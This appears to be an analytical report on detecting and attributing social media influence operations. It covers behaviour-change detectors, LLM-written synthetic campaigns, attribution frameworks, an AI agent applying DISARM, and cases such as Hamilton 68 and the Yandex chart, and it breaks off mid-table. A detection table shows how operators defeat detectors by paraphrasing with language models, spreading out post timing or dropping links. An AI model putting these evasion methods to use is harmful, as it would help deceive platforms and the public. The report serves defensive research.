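Accounts in a campaign may change their behavior because their owners give them a new purpose or want to avoid detection. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tried to use those changes as evidence. They turned each Twitter account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a new post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. A second string recorded whether posts contained text, links, hashtags or images.

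In the version that worked best on influence operations, the software cuts an account's strings into sessions at each long pause and uses file compression to compare each session with the next. If two sessions compressed together take up barely more space than one alone, the account behaved in much the same way both times. The software sorts the differences into ten ranges for actions and ten for content, which gives 20 numbers for each account. It then classifies the account by finding the known accounts with the most similar numbers.

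Detection by behaviour change was tested on 32 campaigns that Twitter had identified, with an equal number of ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for matching accounts by when they posted, 0.56 by hashtags and 0.53 by retweets. Scores for behaviour change ranged from 0.71 for a campaign from Qatar to 1.00 for two others. The older methods did better in some cases, such as a Spanish campaign where matching retweets scored 0.98 and behaviour change 0.81.

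These results are good for a method that uses only 20 numbers and none of the posts' content, but they do not show that it could search a whole platform. The scores imply that it misjudged very roughly 12% of the ordinary accounts. In the example of a million accounts, that would produce about 119,000 false flags and a precision under 4%. For each campaign, the software was also trained on other accounts that Twitter had already linked to that campaign, so the test is better evidence that it can find the remaining members of a known campaign than that it can discover a new one.

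Ordinary users' behaviour also changes. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that an account might look suspicious if it suddenly becomes very active after a long silence. It could be a sleeper account, or it could belong to someone whose town has just flooded. They found that people's behaviour changes moderately on average, neither repeating itself closely nor shifting drastically, but monitors flag individual accounts, and an ordinary user can differ from the average.

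### Why there is so little ground truth

To measure errors, researchers need ground truth, meaning accounts whose real status they know. The operators of a campaign know which accounts belong to it but have strong reasons to hide this. Platforms can judge an account's status better than outside researchers can, but they release only some of their findings, and outside researchers have less access to platform data than they once did.

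Most tests of detectors use lists of accounts that platforms have removed. These tests measure agreement with the platform, which may be wrong. They also favour the kinds of campaign that platforms already know how to find. If a new detector correctly flags an account that Twitter overlooked, the test counts that as a false positive.

Human labels can also be unreliable. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from a collection of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The people who compiled that collection had never claimed that the accounts were automated. Laypeople had apparently labelled other accounts using clues such as a missing profile picture. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to judge an account to be a bot if they opposed its politics. A detector trained on such labels can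 learn this political bias.

Many researchers check their results by judging whether the detected clusters look suspicious. This can expose obvious mistakes, but Mannocci and colleagues point out that it provides no objective standard. An analyst who has just seen 40 accounts linked in a network diagram will probably find something odd about them.

### When every post is worded differently

One way around the shortage is to create a campaign, hide it in real data and see which detectors find it. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) did this with 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 on 195 public Telegram channels, collected for their coverage of the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote posts for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, none of which appeared on Telegram itself. In most versions, each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a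 day as cover and four that pushed a fictional story.

They tested 20 kinds of campaign, with three versions of each. The table shows how well detectors ranked campaign channels above real ones. A score of 1 means every campaign channel ranked above every real one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it suits | Score | Change by the operator | Score after the change |
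|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same words | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own paraphrase | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | Posts appear within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Same link | All posts carry one link | 1.00 | No link | No better than guessing |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vaguer post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

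Operators used to run many accounts by copying text, which took little effort but made their campaigns easier to detect. With a language model, they can produce a hundred different wordings almost as easily as one. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when they suggested looking for repeated hashtags because operators might paraphrase their messages with GPT-2, an early language model.

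Accounts that post varied, AI-written text can still reveal their coordination when they amplify one another. The behaviour-change study also covered a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to spread material such as cryptocurrency scams. Matching retweets or posting times identified these accounts almost perfectly, because they kept amplifying one another.

Comparing the meaning of posts seems suited to catching paraphrase, and it even matched Russian posts with English ones, but its last score in the table is misleading. When channels posted one vague campaign message a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel at best. Setting the detector to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. With ten campaign channels among nearly 200 real ones, that is about eight correct flags and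 more than 30 wrong ones.

The errors varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector based on similar wording had a different bias and flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, though that figure is very rough because there were only eight such channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat one another were at greatest risk, and many small outlets do this because they cannot afford reporters.

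Detection by meaning also brings back the narrative-overlap problem, because as copying disappears, detectors have to rely more on similarities that ordinary political allies share.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation, or digital twin, of the Telegram channels, in which a language model played 100 of them. The simulation matched daily changes in attention to the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, but every detector failed in it. Even the detector that compared meaning scored only about 0.6 and flagged more than half of the innocent channels. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the whole population looked coordinated. This is mainly a warning about testing detectors in simulations, but the same problem could arise in practice if many people let similar models rewrite their posts.

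Some innocent channels in the simulation followed campaign channels and began repeating their stories in their own posts. In each run with a paraphrased campaign, the detector flagged roughly 65 innocent channels, and 11 of them had done this. They took no part in the operation and were closer to victims of it, but their posts resembled the campaign's because it had persuaded them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that telling such channels apart from campaign channels will take evidence beyond content, such as an account's history and the direction of influence.

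## Attribution: naming who is behind a campaign

A network of accounts that post together could belong to a government, a marketing firm or a group of friends. An analyst who names the owner is making an attribution. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) reserve the word for a methodical process of collecting evidence, assessing it and approving it for publication. Their proposal became the Information Influence Attribution Framework, which Smith and colleagues later tested on Russian campaigns.

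### How precise a claim can be

Smith and colleagues distinguish four degrees of precision in attribution. Suppose that fake accounts attack a candidate in a Polish election. The least precise attribution identifies only the territory the operators worked from, such as Russia. The second identifies an organisation, such as a Moscow marketing firm whose employees ran the accounts, but leaves open whether the government wanted the campaign. The third is that the firm acted for the state, which a contract between the firm and a ministry would support. The most precise attribution names the employees and the authority they worked under.

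An internet address in Moscow supports only a claim about where a campaign was run, since private fraudsters work there too. Loose wording hides what kind of link is being claimed. Pamment and Smith examined a database of 520 network removals by Facebook, Google, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and found that about two-thirds clearly named an actor. But some announcements blamed "individuals associated with" a government or party without explaining the association. "Kremlin-backed" is just as vague, since it could mean that the Kremlin paid for a campaign, ordered it or merely liked it.

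### Kinds of evidence and who holds them

The framework has three kinds of evidence, which analysts can draw from three kinds of source. A legal and ethical assessment accompanies them.

| Source | Technical evidence | Behavioural evidence | Contextual evidence | Legal and ethical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Patterns of posting, sharing and following | Content, language, politics, who benefits | Lawsuits, research ethics, risk to the analyst |
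| Proprietary | A platform's internal data | The same patterns in fuller data | The same, plus earlier removals | Commercial and political interests, data protection |
| Classified | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant | Intercepted signals, human informants | Secret political assessments | Strategy towards the actor, political interests, data protection |

Technical evidence consists of the traces an operation leaves in its equipment, accounts and finances. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for substitute websites. They compared registration dates, server addresses and the tracking codes that site owners install to count visitors. Two sites with the same tracking code usually have the same operator. The analysts linked a site to RT only if it matched on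 at least two such indicators, which reduced the risk of coincidental matches. Financial records can be even stronger evidence, but outsiders seldom get them.

Other technical clues are weak even in combination. Smith and colleagues examined the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. An unnamed private person had registered it through a large Russian company. It shared a server address with about 1,700 other sites and used free security certificates. Smith and colleagues accept that harmless sites have these features too, but argue that together they increase confidence. Even together, though, they are much weaker evidence than the known link to Prigozhin, because a small, honest Russian charity might easily have all of them.

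Behavioural evidence concerns how operators work. In one case, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets reported that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. The news agency RIA Novosti cited the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a pro-Russian propagandist. But TASS, another Russian agency, had published the story before Marochko did, so it cannot have started on his channel.

Analysts record such behaviour with DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 entries that separates an operator's goals (tactics) from the ways of pursuing them (techniques). When a Telegram channel published forged billboards of a Polish general to suggest that Poland would annex western Ukraine, analysts gave the forgery the code T0086.003, for deceptively edited images. Shared codes let teams in different countries compare campaigns. But a technique that many operators use, such as photo editing, cannot identify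 any one of them.

Contextual evidence covers a campaign's content, timing and audience, and the interests it serves. It needs the most interpretation, partly because people with no link to a state can share that state's narratives. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adds that countries often have similar priorities, and that one may design a campaign to look like another's.

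The legal and ethical assessment covers how to investigate and whether to name anyone. An analyst might decide not to name an EU resident who spreads pro-Kremlin messages, out of respect for free expression, but reconsider after finding direct links to a Russian company. A government may stay silent to protect an informant. By contrast, in 2018, six months after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal, Britain publicly named two Russian military intelligence officers as responsible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that politicians sometimes avoid an attribution despite strong evidence, or make one when the evidence is weaker.

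### Confidence and state responsibility

Smith and colleagues set out a five-band scale for how likely an attribution is to be right: very low confidence (0–19%), low (20–39%), moderate (40–59%), high (60–79%) and very high (80–100%). They recommend that each major claim come with a confidence range, the kinds of evidence behind it and the main gaps. A single investigation can produce several ranges. For example, analysts may be almost certain that a government runs its official account but much less sure who runs the anonymous accounts that repeat its posts.

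Microsoft uses low, moderate and high confidence but defines them by the quality of the information, without percentages. High confidence means good information or a question that allows a solid judgement, and moderate confidence means plausible information with too little corroboration. Microsoft therefore doesn't mean the same thing by "high confidence" as a NATO-affiliated centre does. Smith and colleagues obscure this difference by placing Microsoft's model on their five-band percentage scale.

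A second scale describes how far a state is responsible. Smith and colleagues adapted it from Jason Healey's Spectrum of State Responsibility, a ten-stage scale originally meant for attributing cyberattacks.

| Stage | The state's role |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the operation |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Would stop it but lacks the laws or skills |
| Ignored | Knows about it and takes no official action |
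| Encouraged | Encourages third parties as a matter of policy |
| Shaped | Gives third parties some support, such as informal coordination |
| Coordinated | Coordinates third parties and helps them, often secretly |
| Ordered | Directs proxies to carry it out |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials take part without the government's approval |
| Executed or integrated (two stages) | Controls it directly, using government staff and resources |

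The first two stages suit hacking better than persuasion. A democracy can outlaw breaking into computers, but a law against influencing foreigners would restrict ordinary speech. Telling the middle stages apart often depends on documents. Officials who repeat a campaign's stories may be encouraging it, while contracts or technical help would be evidence that they coordinate it. Smith and colleagues suggest that a state-shaped campaign may merit a diplomatic protest and a state-integrated one could justify sanctions, so misplacing a campaign by a few stages could have serious consequences.

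### From evidence to a verdict

Smith and colleagues applied the whole framework to the campaign about Ukrainian corruption in the second half of 2023, from which analysts had extracted 86 incidents.

For technical evidence, Smith and colleagues looked at a subset of 50 incidents and found Telegram channels reposting the same material within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a channel called Politika Strany, and channels posing as local Ukrainian media passed them on. Osavul, a commercial monitoring platform, had also identified 462 Russian-affiliated sources and 223 bots spreading stories about corruption. The researchers rated their confidence in this evidence as moderate to high.

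They rated the behavioural evidence as high. It included the fake Ukrainian identities and the near-identical comments that matched templates from the Digital Army of Russia channel. They also rated the contextual evidence as high. The stories matched Russian state messaging and became more frequent at politically useful moments. After President Zelenskyy visited the United States in December 2023, for example, false claims appeared that he had failed to meet American senators' demands for transparency.

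The study concluded with high confidence that the Russian state had shaped or coordinated the campaign. It defined high confidence as 80% or more, which its own scale labels "very high". The concluding chapter also changes the upper end of the range to "state-directed", a term that does not appear among the ten stages. These slips are small, but they occur in a study that recommends standard language, and they show how easily a verdict can change within one document.

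The label "coordinated" is open to more serious doubt. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no payment records, contracts or internal orders. They inferred state support from the use of bots and other infrastructure, amplification by state media, and stories that changed along with official rhetoric. The bots show that someone had resources, but not that the government supplied them. The other signs fit a campaign that officials informally supported, so "state-shaped" seems the safer label. Smith and colleagues have a stronger case against the idea that rogue officials ran the campaign, since official Russian channels openly promoted the same stories.

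### Counting one clue three times

Smith and colleagues justify their confidence by pointing to agreement among "multiple, independent evidence classes". A simple calculation shows how much that confidence depends on the classes being independent.

Suppose the odds that a state is behind a campaign are 1 to 20 before anyone examines the evidence, a probability of about 5%. An analyst then finds three indicators, each five times as likely to appear if the state is responsible as if it is not. Each independent indicator multiplies the odds by 5. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

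- Three independent indicators: 1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25, or about 86%
- Two of the three reflect the same fact: 1/20 × 5 × 5 = 1.25, or about 56%
- All three reflect the same fact: 1/20 × 5 = 0.25, or 20%

The same three lines in a report can therefore justify a confident accusation or none. Indicators are independent in this sense if finding one doesn't change the probability of finding the others, both when we assume the state is responsible and when we assume it isn't. An analyst can test for overlap by asking how surprising the second indicator would be to someone who already knew about the first.

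In the corruption case, the summary lists "simultaneous posting" as technical evidence and "coordinated posting" as behavioural evidence, but both terms describe posts that appeared within minutes of each other. The contextual match with Russian messaging adds little, since it had helped to select the incidents. The comment templates are separate and more specific evidence, but Smith and colleagues describe them in only one incident, and the verdict covers the whole campaign.

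The overlap is only partial, so 20% would be the wrong comparison for this case. Smith and colleagues conclude from their cases that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two categories. The overlap weakens this rule, because indicators from different categories can still come from a single observation.

### Classifying channels and linking incidents

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, starts attribution with the channels that spread a campaign. Its FIMI Exposure Matrix, introduced in March 2025, divides them into four groups. The first two, official state channels and state-controlled outlets, are overt. State-linked channels do not disclose their connection to a state. State-aligned channels behave in line with a state's interests, but analysts have not established a direct link. According to EUvsDisinfo, analysts can attribute the first three groups to a threat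 actor, but not necessarily the fourth.

The fourth group is by far the largest. In its fourth threat report, the EEAS (2026) mapped about 3,000 of the channels most active in the previous year's incidents and classified 86% of them as state-aligned, though it gives 91% elsewhere in the report. Lines on the map join channels that appeared in the same incident, so a channel can be joined to RT because the Russian government controls both or because the channel's owner likes RT's stories.

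The EEAS nevertheless counts all state-aligned channels as covert. Many may well be fronts, but a sympathiser who posts openly has nothing to conceal, and calling that channel covert implies a hidden connection that nobody has established. The matrix is useful for recording how much analysts know about a channel, provided readers don't take "state-aligned" as an attribution.

France's VIGINUM developed another approach, the Information Manipulation Set, and agreed on its definition with the EEAS. A set is a collection of behaviours, tools, techniques and resources that analysts presume come from the same actor, even if they do not know who that is. This lets them say, without naming a government, that the same people probably ran two campaigns.

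EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) describes how a working group applied the idea to Russian operations aimed at Europe. Analysts first record individual incidents, then group them by shared infrastructure and narratives, and finally look for the actor and the intent. The group identified five sets. The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under EU sanctions, runs Doppelganger, Media Brands and Undercut. Doppelganger imitates real news sites, while Media Brands invents new ones. The other two sets are Storm-1516 and Overload.

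Separating the sets matters because several organisations may report the same operation under different names. EU DisinfoLab warns that this produces duplicate reports and makes the threat look larger than it is. EUvsDisinfo blames some of the confusion on writers who use "incident", "campaign" and "threat actor" interchangeably.

Linking incidents to each other does not establish who is responsible for them. The EEAS describes Storm-1516 and Overload as aligned with Russia but does not attribute them to Russia. It also found a network of fake accounts on X that boosted posts from both Overload and Spamouflage, an operation aligned with China. The EEAS thinks the network was for hire and that its operators received lists of posts to promote. An analyst who took boosting by the same accounts as proof of a common author would have mistaken Overload and Spamouflage for a single operation.

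Microsoft stays closer to the original framework. Its analysts use the same three kinds of evidence and rely mostly on open sources, sometimes adding the company's own data. Its model is simpler because it leaves out classified sources and the legal and ethical assessment. A company still has to decide whether to publish an accusation, and Pamment and Smith note that access to markets and fear of retaliatory regulation can influence that decision.

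### What AI can do with the evidence

Technical evidence suits automation because a program can search thousands of sites for the same server address or tracking code. Smith and colleagues also recommend automatic maps of who reposts whom and alerts for unusual audience figures. One pro-Kremlin Telegram channel with more than 3 million subscribers had an engagement rate of 55%, and anything above 50% is generally considered abnormal. Bots or purchased views could explain this, but so could an exceptionally loyal audience, so an analyst who receives such an alert needs other evidence to choose between the explanations.

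Language models can help gather contextual evidence by labelling narratives, translating them and comparing bursts of posts with political events. The EEAS says specific events triggered nearly half of the incidents it recorded in 2025, so the comparison is worth making. But a match is easy to overinterpret, because a program that searches a full political calendar will find an event near almost any spike, and ordinary people also post more about politics when something happens.

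In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system they built to look for behavioural evidence. An agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5 first examines the data without looking for anything suspicious. It then chooses a DISARM technique, such as flooding a discussion with posts, and predicts what the data would look like if someone had used it. The agent writes database queries to test the prediction, scores the result from 0 to 10 and uses what it learned to choose the next technique.

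The system breaks each finding into at most three claims that it can check separately, such as "accounts created in this month belong to the campaign". It tests each claim against labels that people or platforms have already given the accounts. A claim passes if it has a clear threshold, accounts that match the claim have at least three times the odds of belonging to the campaign that other accounts have, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

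Tseng and colleagues tested the agent on two campaigns. One was a Chinese operation on X against the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, with 617 campaign accounts and 157 ordinary ones. The other was a Russian operation in Telegram comments before Moldova's 2025 election, with 584 known bots among 30,297 accounts. The agent investigated 14 techniques in each.

| Campaign | Claims that passed | Techniques with at least one passing claim |
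|---|---|---|
| Russian, on Telegram | 16 of 42 | 9 of 14 |
| Chinese, on X | 8 of 42 | 5 of 14 |
| Both | 24 of 84 (29%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |

The agent also found more than 30 accounts that looked coordinated or automated, which human analysts had missed. The work took about 35 minutes of computing time and cost $11.40. At that price, small newsrooms could afford to run the agent on every suspicious network they came across.

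Of the 84 claims, 60 failed, and the system could identify them only because it had the labels. An investigator looking at a new network has no labels, so whoever reviews the agent's work would receive good and bad leads together, all looking equally official because each has a DISARM code.

One of the best leads was that 97% of the accounts created in August 2018 belonged to the Chinese campaign. But so did about 80% of all accounts in the dataset, so the creation date multiplied the odds by only about 8. If one account in a hundred belonged to a campaign, an equally strong lead would raise the probability that an account belonged to it from 1% to roughly 8%.

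The agent missed accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within minutes of each other, which is one of the more useful signs of coordination. Newer models would probably do better on such tests. However, Tseng and colleagues note that behavioural signals alone cannot distinguish between two bot farms working at the same time, or even between groups working against each other. Other investigators had already attributed both campaigns to China and Russia, so the experiment measured how well AI recognises techniques. Whether AI can use those techniques to identify who is behind a campaign remains untested.

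### Inherited attributions

Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports by 24 organisations on influence operations. Of these, 26 cited another body's attribution and ten added evidence to one, so 36 relied at least partly on outside judgement. In 19, the organisation's own researchers made the attribution, and the remaining four contained none.

The judgement about who was behind a campaign often came from a platform. Pamment and Smith describe how platforms told a small group of approved research teams about a removal in advance and suggested evidence for them to examine. This evidence differed from the data behind the platform's own conclusion and left out the technical evidence. The researchers then tried to corroborate the attribution from public material, sometimes without success. Starting with the platform's answer also makes it easier to find patterns that fit it.

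Suppose a platform attributes a network to Iran, two research groups publish reports that agree, and a newspaper cites all three. If both groups accepted the platform's word on who was responsible, the four sources contain only one attribution, and the calculation for overlapping indicators applies. Any public evidence that the groups found independently should count, but only for what it adds.

An inherited mistake can also become evidence in later cases. Microsoft's model counts patterns from previous platform attributions as contextual evidence, so if a platform wrongly linked one network to Iran, investigators could use that attribution to help link another network to Iran. EU DisinfoLab recommends tagging removed networks with their Information Manipulation Set so that researchers can follow them across platforms. This would help, but wrong tags would spread as easily as correct ones.

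Refusing to use attributions made by others would be a mistake, because platforms and governments hold evidence that they cannot always publish. Smith and colleagues suggest saying openly when a conclusion depends on classified or proprietary material, even if the details must stay secret. They also want analysts to assess how trustworthy the source of the original attribution is. DFRLab did something similar in 2020, when it rated allegations of foreign interference in the US election for credibility, bias, evidence and transparency. A monitoring unit can assess a claim in the same way before repeating it, and can tell readers which evidence its own analysts have seen.

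## Attribution errors: five cases and what caused them

The five cases here can help explain why attribution goes wrong, but they cannot show how often, because monitors seldom publicize their mistakes. Most of the known ones came to light through journalists, rival researchers or leaked emails. Four of the cases involve a clear mistake. The other, Romania's annulled presidential election, is still in dispute.

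### Hamilton 68 and the "Russian bots"

In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a dashboard called Hamilton 68. It followed about 600 Twitter accounts and showed which hashtags and links they promoted. In the dashboard's heading, the Alliance said it was tracking Russian influence operations. It kept the list of accounts secret.

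Its explanation of the method was more careful. Some of the accounts probably belonged to Russian government operations, and others to pro-Russian users with little or no connection to the government. The rest belonged to people who often repeated Russian themes they had picked up from such accounts, perhaps without knowing it.

Many readers took the dashboard for a count of Russian bots. In January 2018, Republicans in Congress were campaigning to publish a classified memo that criticised the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. News reports based on the dashboard said that Russian-linked accounts had increased their use of #ReleaseTheMemo by more than 200,000%. An increase that large can involve few posts. If 600 accounts went from a combined total of one post to 2,001, the increase would be 200,000%, but the average would be little more than three posts per account. Two senior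 Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, cited the dashboard when they asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate. The following month, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, newspapers relied on it again to report that Russian bots were inflaming the argument about guns.

Twitter's staff already had doubts about the dashboard. It collected its data through Twitter's interface, so in October 2017 they used its requests to identify the 644 accounts it followed. The journalist Matt Taibbi, who had access to Twitter's internal messages after Elon Musk bought the company, published the staff's emails in January 2023. In them, Yoel Roth, who later ran trust and safety at Twitter, wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". According to Taibbi, only 36 of the accounts were registered in Russia. Registration is weak evidence by itself, since a Russian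 operator posing as an American would hide it, but Roth could see internal data that the dashboard's makers could not.

The Alliance replied that it had always said the list included real people outside Russia, and that journalists had ignored this. That is partly fair. Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's creators, told BuzzFeed News in February 2018 that he was not convinced by the talk of bots, and that some of the accounts belonged to people who were sincerely enthusiastic about Russia. But the Alliance had chosen the heading. It also kept the list secret, so almost no one except Twitter could check what the dashboard measured, and Twitter's managers decided not to challenge the Alliance publicly.

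Some of the people on the list, such as Joe Lauria, the editor of the American site Consortium News, learned of it more than five years later. People who were never on the list were harmed too, because anyone who wanted the memo published could now be told that the demand came from Moscow. The Alliance retired the dashboard in 2018. Its replacement follows diplomats, officials and state media whose affiliation is public. This avoids accusing private individuals, but means the tool no longer looks for covert accounts.

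### Twitter's 228 Venezuelan accounts

In October 2018, Twitter published the posts of 3,841 accounts that it attributed to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees had posed as Americans around the 2016 election. Researchers began using the data at once. Early in 2019, Twitter removed 228 of the accounts (about 6%) from the dataset because it had become more confident that a separate network in Venezuela had run them.

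The confusion is understandable. Twitter's review of the 2018 midterm elections described accounts in Venezuela that posted spam about divisive American subjects and behaved much like suspected Russian ones. Twitter was right that the 228 accounts were deceptive and wrong only about who ran them. The mistake also did not clear the Russian company. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had long denied any connection with it but boasted in February 2023 of having created it.

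The known damage was mostly to research. Anyone who had downloaded the first version of the data was counting Venezuelan posts as Russian, and correcting the file on Twitter's website did not fix those copies or any detectors trained on them.

This was a good correction because Twitter gave the number of accounts, named the new country and replaced the data. But it did not publish the evidence for either attribution, so outsiders had to trust it both times.

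### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Ten days later, the president declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active for Georgescu in the last two weeks of the campaign, including 797 that dated from 2016 and had done little until then. According to the reports, one TikTok user had also paid $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

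The reports gave less detail about who was responsible. They described Romania as a target of Russian hybrid attacks and compared a hashtag campaign about "balance and uprightness" with one that Russia had run in Ukraine. This evidence was contextual and behavioural, and the published versions documented no payment or order from the Russian state. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Many politicians and newspapers abroad said Russia had manipulated the election through TikTok.

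Two weeks later, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced money for the hashtag campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in the governing coalition and had its own candidate. An agency working for the party had hired influencers to describe the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Many comments under their videos then named Georgescu. The party and the agency denied intending to help him and suggested that someone had hijacked the campaign.

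This considerably weakens the official explanation, because the comparison with Ukraine was about this same campaign. It does not refute the rest, because the party's money does not explain the $381,000 or the dormant accounts that became active in November, and a foreign operator could have exploited a domestic campaign that was already running.

TikTok's evidence is also mixed. The company reported removing more than 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. But documents that the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published in February 2026 show that TikTok told the European Commission it had found no coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The two statements may be compatible if TikTok was distinguishing the engagement seller's customers from a network that the campaign controlled,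 but neither establishes that Russia paid for the promotion.

Prosecutors have since gone further than the original reports. In September 2025, they charged Georgescu and 21 others, mainly over an alleged plan to overturn the constitutional order after the annulment. The prosecutor general also described a Russian campaign of online manipulation. Georgescu denies wrongdoing, and Russia denies interfering. Even if a court convicted the defendants of plotting unrest in December, that would not show who had paid for TikTok videos in November.

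The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, considered the annulment in January 2025 and warned that a court should not cancel an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence, because nobody outside can verify it. More than nine million voters lost a valid election if the attribution was wrong, but if it was right, letting the run-off go ahead might have given the presidency to the beneficiary of a covert foreign campaign. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan won, so the result did not show how people would have voted with him on the ballot.

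### X's location labels

In November 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began showing the country or region where each account was based. Users quickly found that some popular pro-Trump accounts that presented themselves as American were run from elsewhere. MAGA NATION, with almost 400,000 followers, was labelled as based in Eastern Europe. The feature exposed some real deception, but it did not show who was behind these accounts. Someone running one from Eastern Europe may simply have wanted the advertising money that American political content earns.

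X worked out each account's location from technical signals such as the user's internet connection. These signals often show where someone is, but virtual private networks, satellite connections and foreign SIM cards can make a user appear to be in another country. The journalist Motasem Dalloul was in Gaza when X labelled his account as Polish. Many people in Gaza were getting online with electronic SIM cards from foreign companies, which can route their traffic through another country. Israel's foreign ministry used the label to suggest that Dalloul's reporting was fake, and he responded with a video of himself among the ruins.

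X's head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged errors within days. X withdrew a separate field showing where an account was created, which was unreliable for older accounts, and it warns readers when it suspects someone is using a virtual private network. The company also had to deny claims that did not come from its labels. For example, images spread of a label placing the US Department of Homeland Security's account in Israel, but Bier said X had never shown a location for that account.

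On a platform this large, even a tiny error rate would assign many people the wrong location. A journalist in a war zone is also more likely than most to have an unusual internet connection, so the errors would disproportionately affect people whose location matters to their credibility.

### The Yandex chart

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest search company. The Sasovo centre stopped working on 8 October, Kaluga was partly damaged on the 9th, and Vladimir shut down on the 11th. A chart from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, showed "bot" traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to zero. Many people concluded that the strikes had silenced Russia's social media bots.

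The chart was genuine, but it showed automated visits to websites, as Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis for the German research centre CeMAS. Cloudflare measures these visits, which include those by crawlers that collect pages for a search engine. It can hardly observe social bots, which are accounts that imitate people on platforms such as X or Facebook. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) reported that bots had made 99.6% of the requests from this network. A search company's crawlers would easily account for such a high share, but the Ukrainian site presented the fall as a blow to bots that spread disinformation and support pro-Russian parties in Europe.

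Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the strikes had reduced the number of bots promoting pro-Kremlin hate, as Allnutt reported in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections. A misread chart was now being used as an argument about military targets. Yandex's own statements, which Maldita.es collected in *Preguntas y respuestas de la caída de los servidores Yandex* (2026), were about restoring its services.

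Other people saw the data as confirming their suspicions about groups or causes they disliked. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a chart that appeared to show online activity around the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) collapsing after the strikes. Users of X pointed to a fall in posts containing "Free Palestine" and "Genocide". According to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026), researchers replied that some of these graphs included an unfinished day. An incomplete day's count can make activity appear to fall even when it hasn't.

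Several outlets quickly explained the mistake. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a running tracker of the claim, lists corrections from The Verge, The Independent and Euronews by 12 October. The Verge noted that bot traffic from Russia as a whole looked normal. Zdechovský admitted that he should have checked the unsourced AfD chart more thoroughly. Two days later, Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) reported that search crawling had stopped but that malicious bots had moved to other networks. Even this is weak evidence about social media, since Cloudflare's "malicious" traffic includes things like attempts to overload a website or break into accounts.

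The findings from social media are more complicated than the corrections suggest. Maldita.es cites several monitors of Russian campaigns who saw no unusual fall in the accounts they follow. The monitoring company LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it tracks had kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). But Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, found a fall. It used Osavul, the commercial platform that also supplied data for the Ukrainian corruption study, to select 5,201 Facebook and Telegram accounts with signs of inauthentic behaviour. *Los bots rusos caen un 84 % tras ataques a Yandex* (Luis A., 2026) gives the daily counts.

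| October 2026 | Strike | Messages from the suspect accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 4,032 |
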